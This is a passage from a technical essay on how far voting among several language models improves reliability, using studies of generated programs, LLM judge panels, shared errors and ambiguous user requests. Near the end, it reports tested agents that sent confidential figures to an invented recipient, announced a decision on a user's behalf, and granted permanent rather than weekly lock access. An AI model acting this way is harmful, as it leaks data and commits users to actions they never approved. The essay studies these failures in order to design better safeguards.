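Voting raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. Effectiveness was 0.43 with three and 0.44 with five, so voting delivered less than half the expected gain. The calculation of *R*indep treats all tests as equally hard, but some are harder than others. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from hard tests that many programs fail for different reasons, which reduces the benefit to an operator just as failing for the same reason would.

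| What the three programs share or vary | All the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helps most. Three programs from one model deliver about a quarter of the possible gain, even though they may differ in language and prompt, and the figure drops to 0.24 with five. Changing the prompt makes almost no difference. This is discouraging for designs like the battery planner, whose six runs shared one model and one prompt, though figures measured on programs may not apply to its removal lists.

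OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair of models, and groups of three drawn from those two reached an effectiveness of 0.59. Weak models tended to fail alike. No mixture was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98, and the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. An operator who knows which model is best for a task may do better to use only that model than to let weaker ones outvote it. Voting is more useful to an operator who doesn't know which model is best, or who worries about an occasional very faulty program, like the Python one with 10,469 failures.

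Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on the overall size of a grid when the answer depended on how its values were arranged. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. All twelve models are well behind the best models of late 2026. The stronger of the twelve failed in ways less similar to other models, but each still repeated its own mistakes.

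### A flaw in the specification

Both 2026 experiments used specifications carefully written to be clear. Nogueira and colleagues chose problems with a single correct behaviour and describe their setting as a best case for independence. According to Shape of Code, people often suspect the shared specification of causing common mistakes, but there is no known published study of this.

If a typing error had changed "greater than" to "less than" in condition 1, which concerns the distance between two points, 48 careful agents would all implement the condition as written. Their programs would agree on all million inputs, and a reference program written from the same document would agree with them, so the experiment would record no failures. Voting cannot remove an error in the specification when every program follows it. Two designs from before 1986 varied the specification to address this problem.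 In one, the developers wrote two independent specifications and used mathematical techniques to check them against each other before anyone wrote a program. In the other, Avižienis and a colleague used specifications in three languages, one of them English, but one person had written all three, and Knight and Leveson considered them independent only in syntax.

If an agent rewords a user's request three times and gives each wording to a different model, all three wordings come from one reading, so they share any mistake in it. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses a language model to generate variants of an existing program and checks that they are equivalent. This can protect against compiler faults, but it preserves any misunderstanding in the original program. A user's request normally has one author and one wording, and if that wording fits two people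 called Sam, adding more interpreters does not reveal which one the user meant.

Requests also lack the exact outputs that made this counting possible. A computer can easily compare 241 true-or-false values, yet the angle conditions still produced failures that were differences between two acceptable answers. ORA had raised this objection to the 1986 experiment and proposed running the reference program several times with slightly altered numbers and accepting any answer it gave. No such adjustment exists for a sentence. One interpreter might draft "Today's meeting is off" and another "We'll need to find another time". If both picked the same Sam and the same meeting, an exact comparison of the address and the calendar entry would find no difference. But only the second draft promises Sam a new date, which the user never mentioned.

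## How many independent opinions a panel of models gives

A vote among three coding agents failed whenever two of their programs contained the circle fault. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) expect voting to be much more reliable. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, they propose that companies split each task into small steps, have several models do each step, and accept the majority's answer. They calculate that models that each get 5% of steps wrong can together meet a target of 3.4 errors per million steps, a standard Motorola set for its manufacturing. The calculation assumes that the models err independently, but measurements on panels of nine to 32 models suggest that they don't. By a common measure, such panels give about two independent opinions.

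### Voting on every step

In the proposed system, a planning model splits a task such as checking an invoice into steps like extracting the line items. The system then runs each step five times, either on one model or on models from different developers. To match answers that are worded differently, software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups answers whose numbers are close, so "$5M" and "5 million" count as votes for the same answer. If no group is large enough, the system adds four runs at a time, up to a total of 13. A language model then picks the best answer from the largest group. This grouping would be risky for the office assistant, because two emails that differ only in the recipient's surname mean nearly the same thing and could be grouped together.

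If each run is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the majority of *n* runs is wrong with a probability of at most

*P*(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs are wrong. With *p* at 5%, this gives 0.116% for five runs and about one in a million for 13. The published figure for 13 runs is 3.4 per million, which is the target itself. Patel and colleagues explain in an appendix that their error rates follow directly from the formula, so the rates are predictions and not counts of observed mistakes.

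They justify independence by giving each run a different random seed and some freedom in its choice of words, which a setting called temperature controls. They also report how strongly errors correlate, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two runs fail on exactly the same steps. Varying the temperature lowered the correlation between runs of one model from 0.42 to 0.18, and mixing model families lowered it to about 0.08. For errors with correlation ρ, they derive the bound

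(1 − ρ) × *P*(*n*) + ρ × *p*.

With Patel and colleagues' best figure of 0.08, the second term alone comes to 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million steps, more than a thousand times the target of 3.4. Going from five runs to 13 lowers the bound only from about 5,100 to 4,000. They nevertheless conclude that the design tolerates correlations of up to about 0.99. This looks like an algebra error, because solving their bound for the target with 13 runs gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005.

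Repeated runs of one model may be even less independent than Patel and colleagues report. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. They ran each model three times at the temperature that Patel and colleagues recommend. The median correlation between runs of the same model was 1.00, and a majority vote of three runs was hardly better than one run. Between models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6. Li and Hai's scale treats each vote as a cut-off on a hidden score, which gives higher numbers than comparing the errors directly. When models are wrong about a third of the time, 0.6 on this scale corresponds to roughly 0.4 on the scale that Patel and colleagues use, which is five times the 0.08 they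 report.

A model can also give the same answer repeatedly and be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes results from 53 graduate students who asked models hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini did better when told to reason step by step, with a wrong majority answer in 28% of cases at the same level of agreement. Both models are old, but neither result supports treating repeated answers as independent evidence.

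### Nine judges and their error vectors

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families: two models each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each judge read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "a man is playing a guitar on stage" neither implies nor contradicts "the man is a professional musician". One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

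For each judge, Kohli wrote down a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right. The resulting list of 1,000 digits is the judge's *error vector*. Nine judges form 36 pairs, and for each pair the correlation between the two vectors is

φ = (*b* − *e*₁*e*₂) / √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) × *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)),

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the judges' error rates and *b* is the share of items that both get wrong. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 32% of items, which is about average for this panel. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 10.2% of items. At the panel's average correlation of 0.391, both are wrong on 18.7%.

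Kohli then converts the average correlation into an *effective number of votes*, using a formula from survey statistics that corrects for respondents who resemble one another. For *k* judges,

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × mean correlation).

This is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much from item to item as the panel's does. With no correlation, nine judges count as nine, and with perfect correlation they count as one. The measured correlation gives

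*n*_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

At a correlation of 0.391, five judges give 1.95 effective votes, and adding more judges can't raise that above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the temperature left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Using only the best judge from each family didn't help either, as those seven judges gave 1.93.

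Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 judges on the three collections of questions that Kohli used, and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also show that the answer depends on what one counts. An error vector records that a judge was wrong but not which wrong label it chose. When they compared the panel's mix of labels with the mix that people gave, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 independent people. A measure of how varied the judges' deviations were gave 4.2 to 6.5.

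Kohli's comparison with people gives 5.79 effective votes for ten human labels per item, and 4.78 and 4.03 on the other two collections. People therefore seem to err more independently than models, but the comparison favours them because their most common label defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make doesn't count as a mistake.

### Nine votes against the best judge

Kohli compared the panel's majority vote with its best judge and with a simulation in which the judges made their usual kinds of mistakes independently of one another.

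| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference, main set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| Sentence inference, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On the main set, the panel beat its best judge, Qwen3-32B (the model behind the battery planner), by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. On the other three tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But an operator can identify the best judge only by testing all of them on questions with known answers. The average judge on the main set was right 67.5% of the time, so picking a judge at random would, on average, do 4.5 points worse than using the panel.

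The shortfall from independent voting on the main set is 22 points, with a 95% interval of 19.5 to 24.1. As with the generated programs, hard items may account for some of it. The simulation allows for this by sorting items into three levels of difficulty by how much people disagreed about them, but human disagreement is only a rough guide to which items are hard for a model. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the shortfall with three levels and 13.5% with ten, and a better measure might explain more.

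Kohli tried two ways of weighting the votes: giving more weight to the more accurate judges, and using a standard method that estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone. The better of the two closed at most 11% of the shortfall on any task. Removing a judge sometimes worked better. The panel's accuracy rose by 1.3 points without Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

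A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations that labels products for online shops. The judges' mean correlation of 0.36 gives about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed each of its members. The formula measures overlap between errors, but whether a vote beats the best member also depends on how much better that member is than the others.

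### What a dissenting vote is worth

A panel that votes no better than its best member can still warn an operator when its members disagree. Patel and colleagues describe a case in which agents split three to two over whether a security flaw was "critical" or "high", and the split prompted a human review. Kohli's counts show how good such a warning would be.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of them, which leaves about 29 errors. At least one judge dissented on the other 681 items, and the majority was right on 63.1% of those, which leaves about 251 errors. An alarm on any dissent would therefore catch about 90% of the panel's roughly 280 errors, but it would flag more than two thirds of all items. Kohli also gives the accuracy for each vote split, so readers can work out how an alarm that ignores one or two dissenters would perform.

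| Alarm sounds if | Items flagged | Errors caught | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge dissents | 681 | 251 of 280 | 10% | 60% |
| At least two dissent | 503 | 213 of 280 | 24% | 40% |
| At least three dissent | 344 | 157 of 280 | 44% | 26% |

The false positive rate here is the share of correct majority answers that the alarm flags. If the operator ignored cases where only one model disagrees, they would make 178 fewer checks but miss 38 more errors. Checking these cases is worthwhile if missing an error is worse than making about five checks, assuming the checker always gets the answer right.

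Li and Hai tested this kind of choice. They set the number of models that had to approve an item according to how serious a wrong acceptance was relative to a wrong rejection. This reduced their measure of expected loss from 60.25 under a simple majority to 52.50, with errors treated as independent. Accounting for the measured correlations reduced it only to 50.77. An operator who knows how serious each kind of mistake is can therefore get most of the benefit without measuring any correlation.

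The alarm rates in the table are probably much higher than an operator would see on ordinary material. Kohli divided the items into thirds by how much people disagreed on them and drew equal numbers from each. At least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 items. Easier items would produce fewer alarms and fewer errors to catch.

The 29 unanimous errors are silent failures, and no rule based on dissent can catch them. Kohli found that the nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of unanimous items, whereas independent judges would be wrong on only about 0.02%. All nine judges got the same 51 items wrong, but on about 22 of these they chose different wrong labels, and that disagreement would have raised an alarm. Of the 51, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. This fits the advice in *Scaling Sameness*, a Gradient Institute guide for organisations that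 use several agents together, to treat unanimous agreement on ambiguous or unfamiliar cases as a possible warning sign.

### When every model is wrong

The effective number of votes depends only on pairs of judges. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that an operator should instead measure β, the share of questions that every model on the panel gets wrong. A majority vote must return one of the models' answers, as must a *router*, a program that chooses one model for each question. Neither can be right when every model is wrong, so their accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. This limit doesn't apply to a system that passes the question to a person, provided it has a signal for when to do so.

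Pairwise correlations don't determine β. Suppose three models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. In Case A, all three fail on the same 10 questions, and each also fails alone on 10 others. In Case B, each pair of models fails together on 10 questions that the third model gets right, and no model makes any other errors.

| Out of 100 questions | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is wrong on | 20 | 20 |
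| Each pair is wrong together on | 10 | 10 |
| All three are wrong on | 10 | 0 |
| The majority is wrong on | 10 | 30 |

In both cases, every pair of models has a correlation of 0.375 and the formula gives 1.7 effective votes. Yet voting halves the error rate in Case A and raises it by half in Case B. Disagreement among the models reveals none of the majority's errors in Case A, because all of those errors are unanimous, but it reveals every majority error in Case B.

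Chen measured β on a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and many small models. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. A standard statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. That is below the interval, but the difference is only about nine problems. Some of the 17 may not be real failures, because a wrong answer key, or a grading program that rejects a correct answer for its format, would also make all 67 models appear to fail. Chen had already corrected one grading program that misread long answers. On 63 hard programming problems attempted by 18 models, all 18 failed on the same five.

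A smaller panel drawn from the same pool can only have the same β or a higher one, since fewer models have to fail. Adding models can therefore raise the best possible score, but reaching that score requires choosing the right model for each question. On the mathematics problems, the best single model scored 83.6%, while always choosing the right model would have scored 94.8%. Chen built four routers to pick a model for each question in a separate set and found that none gained much over using the best model throughout. One router, a language model that read each question along with a description of every model's strengths, chose the same model every time.

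### Different companies, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how far choosing models from several companies lowers the correlation. It used multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Picking wrong answers at random would give 13% and 33%, respectively.

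Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. Even after controlling for company, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. When a strong model is wrong, another strong model is therefore more likely than a weak one to repeat the error. But strong models make fewer mistakes, so a panel of them may still fail together less often.

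Kohli also found that models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families, with average correlations of about 0.44 and 0.39. The three most similar pairs all combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had one of the lowest, at 0.16. The difference was larger in *SynthAVE*, at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In the experiments with generated code, mixing models also helped more than changing the prompt.

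Li and colleagues found that an operator can improve a panel by choosing members according to their measured errors. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. The best replacements were weaker models, ranked 15th to 32nd for accuracy, which took the place of strong models whose errors overlapped. These swaps raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and their measured variety by 25% to 56%.

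### Finding shared mistakes without an answer key

Choosing a panel in this way requires questions with known answers. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) investigated how much of the shared error an operator could find without known answers. They had pairs of models, drawn from 15 models in five families, judge whether claims were true. They read each model's judgement both from its answer and with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to recognise true claims from the model's internal activity.

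A shared mistake occurs when both models accept a false claim. Rearranging the correlation formula gives its frequency:

*b* = *e*₁*e*₂ + φ × √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) × *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

The first term would remain even if the errors were independent. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If both models are wrong on 20% of false claims, that should reduce shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% would reduce them further, to 6.8%. In the experiment, shared mistakes fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with that probe but rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, with another type. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator learns far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

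Gorbett and colleagues find shared mistakes without an answer key by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one, and two models that accept both share that mistake. For the office assistant, the claims could be "the user means Sam Okafor" and "the user means Sam Reyes", as long as the user means only one person.

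The method misses models that are consistently wrong. If both interpreters wrongly accept Reyes and reject Okafor, their answers contain no contradiction and look the same as correct agreement. On three of the test collections, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. Contradictions alone could prove that only 2% to 11% of it was false.

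Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' internal activity to pick out the shared mistakes among the claims that both probes accepted. It ranked a shared mistake as more suspicious than a correct agreement 82% of the time on the kind of claim it had trained on, but only 64% to 66% of the time on unfamiliar collections. Guessing would give 50%. Using both models' activity worked no better than using one model's. Operators also can't use such a detector without access to a model's internal activity, which companies that sell closed models don't usually give.

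### From test questions to user requests

The models in these experiments judged sentences, claims and product labels, or solved problems in mathematics, science and programming. None of them interpreted a request to an agent, and no attacker chose the questions, as one might when looking for text that misleads several models at once. The formulas and the method of counting errors apply equally to user requests, but the values of 2.18 effective votes and 90% of errors caught don't transfer.

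The format of the question may matter as much as its subject. Chen gave models graduate-level science questions both with and without the answer options. With the options, there was no question among 130 that every model got wrong. Without them, every model failed on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%, with an interval of 6.2% to 22.0%. When dozens of models choose among four options, at least one model is likely to guess right. A user's request comes without options, so an interpreter has to come up with the right reading itself. But open-ended answers can be wrong in many different ways, so models that all fail are less likely to give the same wrong answer.

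The closest experiment to interpreting what a user means comes from school tutoring. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models read 100 conversations between students and a mathematics tutor and diagnosed what was going wrong for each student. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.78, but each model agreed with the human diagnosis at only 0.52 to 0.60. Someone who saw only the models' answers might have thought the diagnoses were reliable.

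An operator could repeat Kohli's count of effective votes on the requests its own assistant receives. The estimate stabilized after about 200 to 300 items, so the sample need not be large. The hard part is making the answer key, because somebody has to record what the user wanted for each request, and only the user can say what a message like "tell Sam" meant.

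## Ambiguous requests and the limits of agreement

The user who said "tell Sam" had one Sam in mind, but the words may fit Sam Okafor and Sam Reyes equally well. If one interpreter picks Okafor and another picks Reyes, both readings are reasonable. Their disagreement shows that the user left out a detail that a vote can't supply.

Interpreters can disagree in this way without either of them detecting the ambiguity. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Tang and colleagues distinguish *world ambiguity*, the number of correct answers a question allows, from *model ambiguity*, the number of those answers that a given model can produce. A model that can produce only the 2016 answer will name Johansson every time, so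 its outputs give no sign that the question is ambiguous. A second model that can produce only the 1967 answer would reveal the ambiguity by disagreeing. This is a reason to mix models, although even the strongest model they tested could produce far fewer correct answers than the questions allowed.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

In *Knowing but Not Showing* (May 2026), Su and Cardie tested whether models notice ambiguity and whether they then ask about it. They took 1,000 factual questions from an existing collection. Annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and written 2,460 rewrites of these, each with a single meaning. The other 425 were clear.

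Ten models received each question in two separate prompts. One asked for an answer, and another model sorted the responses into answers, refusals and clarifying questions. The other asked whether the question was ambiguous and, if so, what it could mean.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
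|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
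| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The models almost never asked for clarification. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B asked for it on clear questions more often than the other models did, and more often than they themselves did on ambiguous questions. The prompt called for an answer, so an assistant with explicit permission to ask would probably ask more.

The title's claim of "knowing" has weaker support. Most of the models also judged about half or more of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished clear questions from ambiguous ones. GPT-4.1 called 52% of the single-meaning rewrites ambiguous. An operator who escalated whenever one of these models reported ambiguity would often interrupt users over clear requests.

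Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made most of them ask even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. An address book search that returns a plausible Sam might have the same effect on an office assistant.

All ten models are old, but *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and 16 newer models on 263 pairs of agent tasks. In each pair, one task is clear and the other has a single defect that should make the agent refuse or ask. When the defect was an ambiguous action, the best model, GLM-5, handled both tasks correctly in 53.3% of pairs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 33.3%. Each category of defect has fewer than 40 pairs, so the ranking is uncertain, but no model came close to being reliable.

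### Why repeated samples agree

An operator might run one model several times and treat differing outputs as a sign of ambiguity. This fails when the model has a favourite reading. Suppose half the users who say "tell Sam" mean Okafor and half mean Reyes, but the model picks Okafor 95% of the time. Five runs then all agree with probability

0.95⁵ + 0.05⁵ ≈ 77%,

although Okafor is the wrong choice for half the users. If the model's choices were divided as evenly as the users' intentions, five runs would agree only about 6% of the time. Repeated samples measure how strongly the model prefers a reading, which may have little to do with how likely the user is to mean it.

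*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) reports such a preference in Qwen3 4B, a small open model. The model was given ambiguous database requests such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. It produced 21.2% of the valid queries in a single sample and 24.2% in ten samples combined. The ten samples missed at least one valid query for every one of the 131 requests. The model also got many clear requests wrong, so poor database skills explain some of the missing queries, but they alone would hardly explain why it never produced a full set.

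Other measures of uncertainty have the same weakness. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 of them on 539 questions, each in a clear version, a version with several acceptable answers, and a version without a key detail. Models looked more certain when the detail was missing and less certain when several answers were acceptable, even though a request to name any desert animal needs no clarification. Answers can therefore agree when a request is ambiguous and disagree when there is nothing to clarify.

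*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes a method that avoids repeated sampling, which multiplies the computation needed for every step an agent takes. With each action, the model outputs its confidence in the action and a separate score, from 0 to 1, for how incomplete the request seems. If the second score reaches a threshold, the software replaces the action with a question. In a simulated household where half the tasks lacked a detail, the method's F1 score, which penalises both missed and needless questions, was 73% higher than that of a method using a single confidence score. The method still depends on the model detecting that something is missing.

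### Looking for missing concepts

A model may give only one reading of a request even when asked for two. In *Ambiguity Resolution in Text-to-Structured Data Mapping*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B for two interpretations of "Show all Spanish-speaking gate agents and pilots", and it gave two wordings of the same one. When they inserted a meaningless placeholder before "pilots", it gave both readings, one in which the pilots must also speak Spanish and one in which only the gate agents must.

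Hu and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, or concepts, to see what the placeholder had changed. It had activated a concept associated with starting a new paragraph or point. Strengthening that concept without the placeholder also produced both readings. They conclude that models overlook ambiguity because a concept is missing from their internal representation of the request. This experiment used only one sentence, which is weak evidence for a general theory, but they tested a detector based on the theory more widely.

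A simpler detector would turn each interpretation into a vector and measure the distance between them, much as the Six Sigma Agent does to group answers. But such vectors mostly reflect the words, and rival readings of a sentence tend to share their words. In the example, the two readings were 0.13 apart, while one of them was 0.17 from the question itself. The alternative works as follows:

1. Llama sees two worked examples and writes two interpretations of the question.
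2. The autoencoder records which concepts the question and each interpretation activate.
3. A filter, built from example sentences, removes concepts that single words activate on their own. The remaining concepts reflect how the words fit together.
4. For each sentence, the software calculates how the remaining concepts would respond to small changes in the autoencoder's weights. It repeats this while scaling the weights from zero to their trained values. Multiplying and summing the responses of two sentences, *x* and *y*, gives their similarity, *K*(*x*, *y*).
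5. The distance between them is *D*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *K*(*x*, *y*) / √(*K*(*x*, *x*) × *K*(*y*, *y*)).
6. If the average of the three distances between the question and its two interpretations is above a threshold, the software labels the question ambiguous.

By this measure, the two readings in the example are 0.043 apart, farther than either is from the question. On database requests, the method was right 86.25% of the time, compared with 77.75% for distances between Llama's own vectors and 70% for a model designed to produce such vectors. However, the clear questions in this test were interpretations written by Llama, so the detector may partly be responding to Llama's style. The detector also requires access to the model's internal activity. In "tell Sam", the ambiguity comes from the address book, so a detector that examines only the sentence would probably miss it.

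### Several answers, each with its reading

Saparina and Lapata train a model to give up to five answers in one response, each with the reading of the request it is based on. For the film request, the model would return one query labelled as applying the budget to both genres and another labelled as applying it only to thrillers. The model can avoid repeating the first reading because that reading is in its context when it writes the second, which is not the case when answers are sampled separately.

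Training requires a list of valid answers for each request but no written interpretations. The model makes 16 attempts at each request, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely in future. If *m* of the model's answers match different valid ones, the score is

*m* / (number of valid answers) for an ambiguous request, and
*m* / (number of answers given) for a clear one.

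For an ambiguous request with two valid queries, the model scores ½ for giving one and 1 for giving both, even if it adds a wrong third query. For a clear request, adding a wrong query to the right one halves the score. The researchers also repeated ambiguous examples until they outnumbered clear ones three to one. Without this repetition, the model learned to give a single answer, and it found every valid query for 9.2% of ambiguous database requests instead of 74.1%.

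GPT-5.4, which was given instructions but not trained for the task, found every valid query for at most 16.0% of these requests. The comparison favours the trained model, a version of Qwen3 4B, because it was trained on the same collection. On a collection it had not been trained on, it scored 49.1%, against 38.2% for a much larger Qwen model without the training. The method also produces unnecessary alternatives. When the researchers used it to train a model on questions about short passages, only 40.7% of the answers that model gave to clear questions were correct.

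A list of answers saves the user a round of conversation but gives them more to read. A clarifying question is shorter, but the user has to wait for it and know enough to answer it. For example, Saparina and Lapata describe a question about which state ruled Silesia, where the user would have to name a century to get the right answer. In their tests with simulated users, clarifying questions led to every valid query for 63.4% of ambiguous database requests, a smaller share than listing the answers did. They did not measure how much effort either approach takes real people.

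The number of missing details matters too. *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) puts a separate model in front of the agent to question the user before work begins. Its vague test tasks lacked 3.7 details on average, with about three suggested options for each. Four details with three options each allow 81 readings, too many to list, but four questions would settle them. Most of the details were not essential. A user looking for the best yoga class in "my city" has to name the city but can leave "best" to the agent. Only 19% of the missing details were rated most important, so a system that asked only about those would average fewer than one question per vague task.

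When a database search is ambiguous, a system can run a query for each of two interpretations and show both results. It can't usefully do the same when a user asks it to email Sam and has two contacts with that name. For many actions, the system therefore has to list the possible interpretations and ask the user to choose one.

### Rewording a request

An agent that understands a request should do the same thing when the user rewords it. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *INTENTEST* with a tool they later renamed TAI3. TAI3 takes each input to an agent's tools, such as the start time of a guest's access to a smart lock, and divides the possible values into valid, invalid and missing. A language model writes an everyday request for each kind of value, then rewords it to make the agent more likely to make a mistake, checking that the meaning stays the same. A smaller model picks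 the five rewordings from which the original intent is hardest to recover, and TAI3 runs the agent on those.

The researchers tested agents based on three models with 80 tool functions. Depending on the model and the field of work, TAI3 found at least one error for 51% to 83% of the kinds of valid value, 46% to 85% of the invalid ones and 51% to 82% of the missing ones. These are not error rates for ordinary requests, because TAI3 looks for confusing wordings and gets five attempts. If the attempts were independent, an 18% chance of error on each would expose an error 63% of the time.

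The lock examples, from an agent based on GPT-4o mini, show one failure of each type. The agent scheduled a guest's visit for 29 February 2022, a date that doesn't exist. When a user asked for weekly access, which the lock doesn't support, the agent granted permanent access. When a user said only "tomorrow", it gave the guest access for the whole day without asking about the time.

Feng and colleagues also tried some of the requests by hand on finished products. Proxy AI, a commercial email assistant, was asked to reply to Sarah Jones with confidential financial projections. It instead wrote a new email and sent the figures to an invented address for a Sarah Johnson. Another agent, told to answer unread emails, replied to one the user had already read, announcing on the user's behalf a decision to stay with the company.

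Some of the errors that TAI3 counts may come from ambiguous requests. One of its rewording strategies replaces a specific priority level with words like "important" and "urgent". A language model judges whether the new request keeps the original meaning, but a person might read it differently. In that case, an agent that picks another priority has made a reasonable choice, though it could still have asked for clarification.

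### When a split matters

Suppose a user tells the office assistant, "Delete the invoices and contracts from March." Interpreter A applies "from March" to both and selects 30 invoices and 10 contracts. Interpreter B applies it only to the contracts and selects the same 10 contracts plus all 330 invoices in the folder. Whether this disagreement matters depends on what would happen to the files under each reading.

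If the folder contained only March invoices, both interpreters would select the same 40 files. The assistant could delete them without asking, since the user's answer wouldn't change which files it deleted. Tang and colleagues likewise treat two clarifications as equivalent when they lead to the same answer.

When the older invoices are present, the two readings lead to different actions. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, the assistant can delete the 40 files that both readings include, tell the user that 300 older invoices remain, and offer to delete those too. The user can correct a wrong guess with a click or two.

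If deletion is permanent, the assistant should first ask, "All invoices, or only those from March?" It should wait for the answer before deleting even the 40 files that both readings include, because the user may have meant something else, such as files that arrived in March but have an earlier date.

The rule follows from comparing costs. Let *p* be the probability that the chosen reading is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. Asking is worthwhile when

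*p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / *L*.

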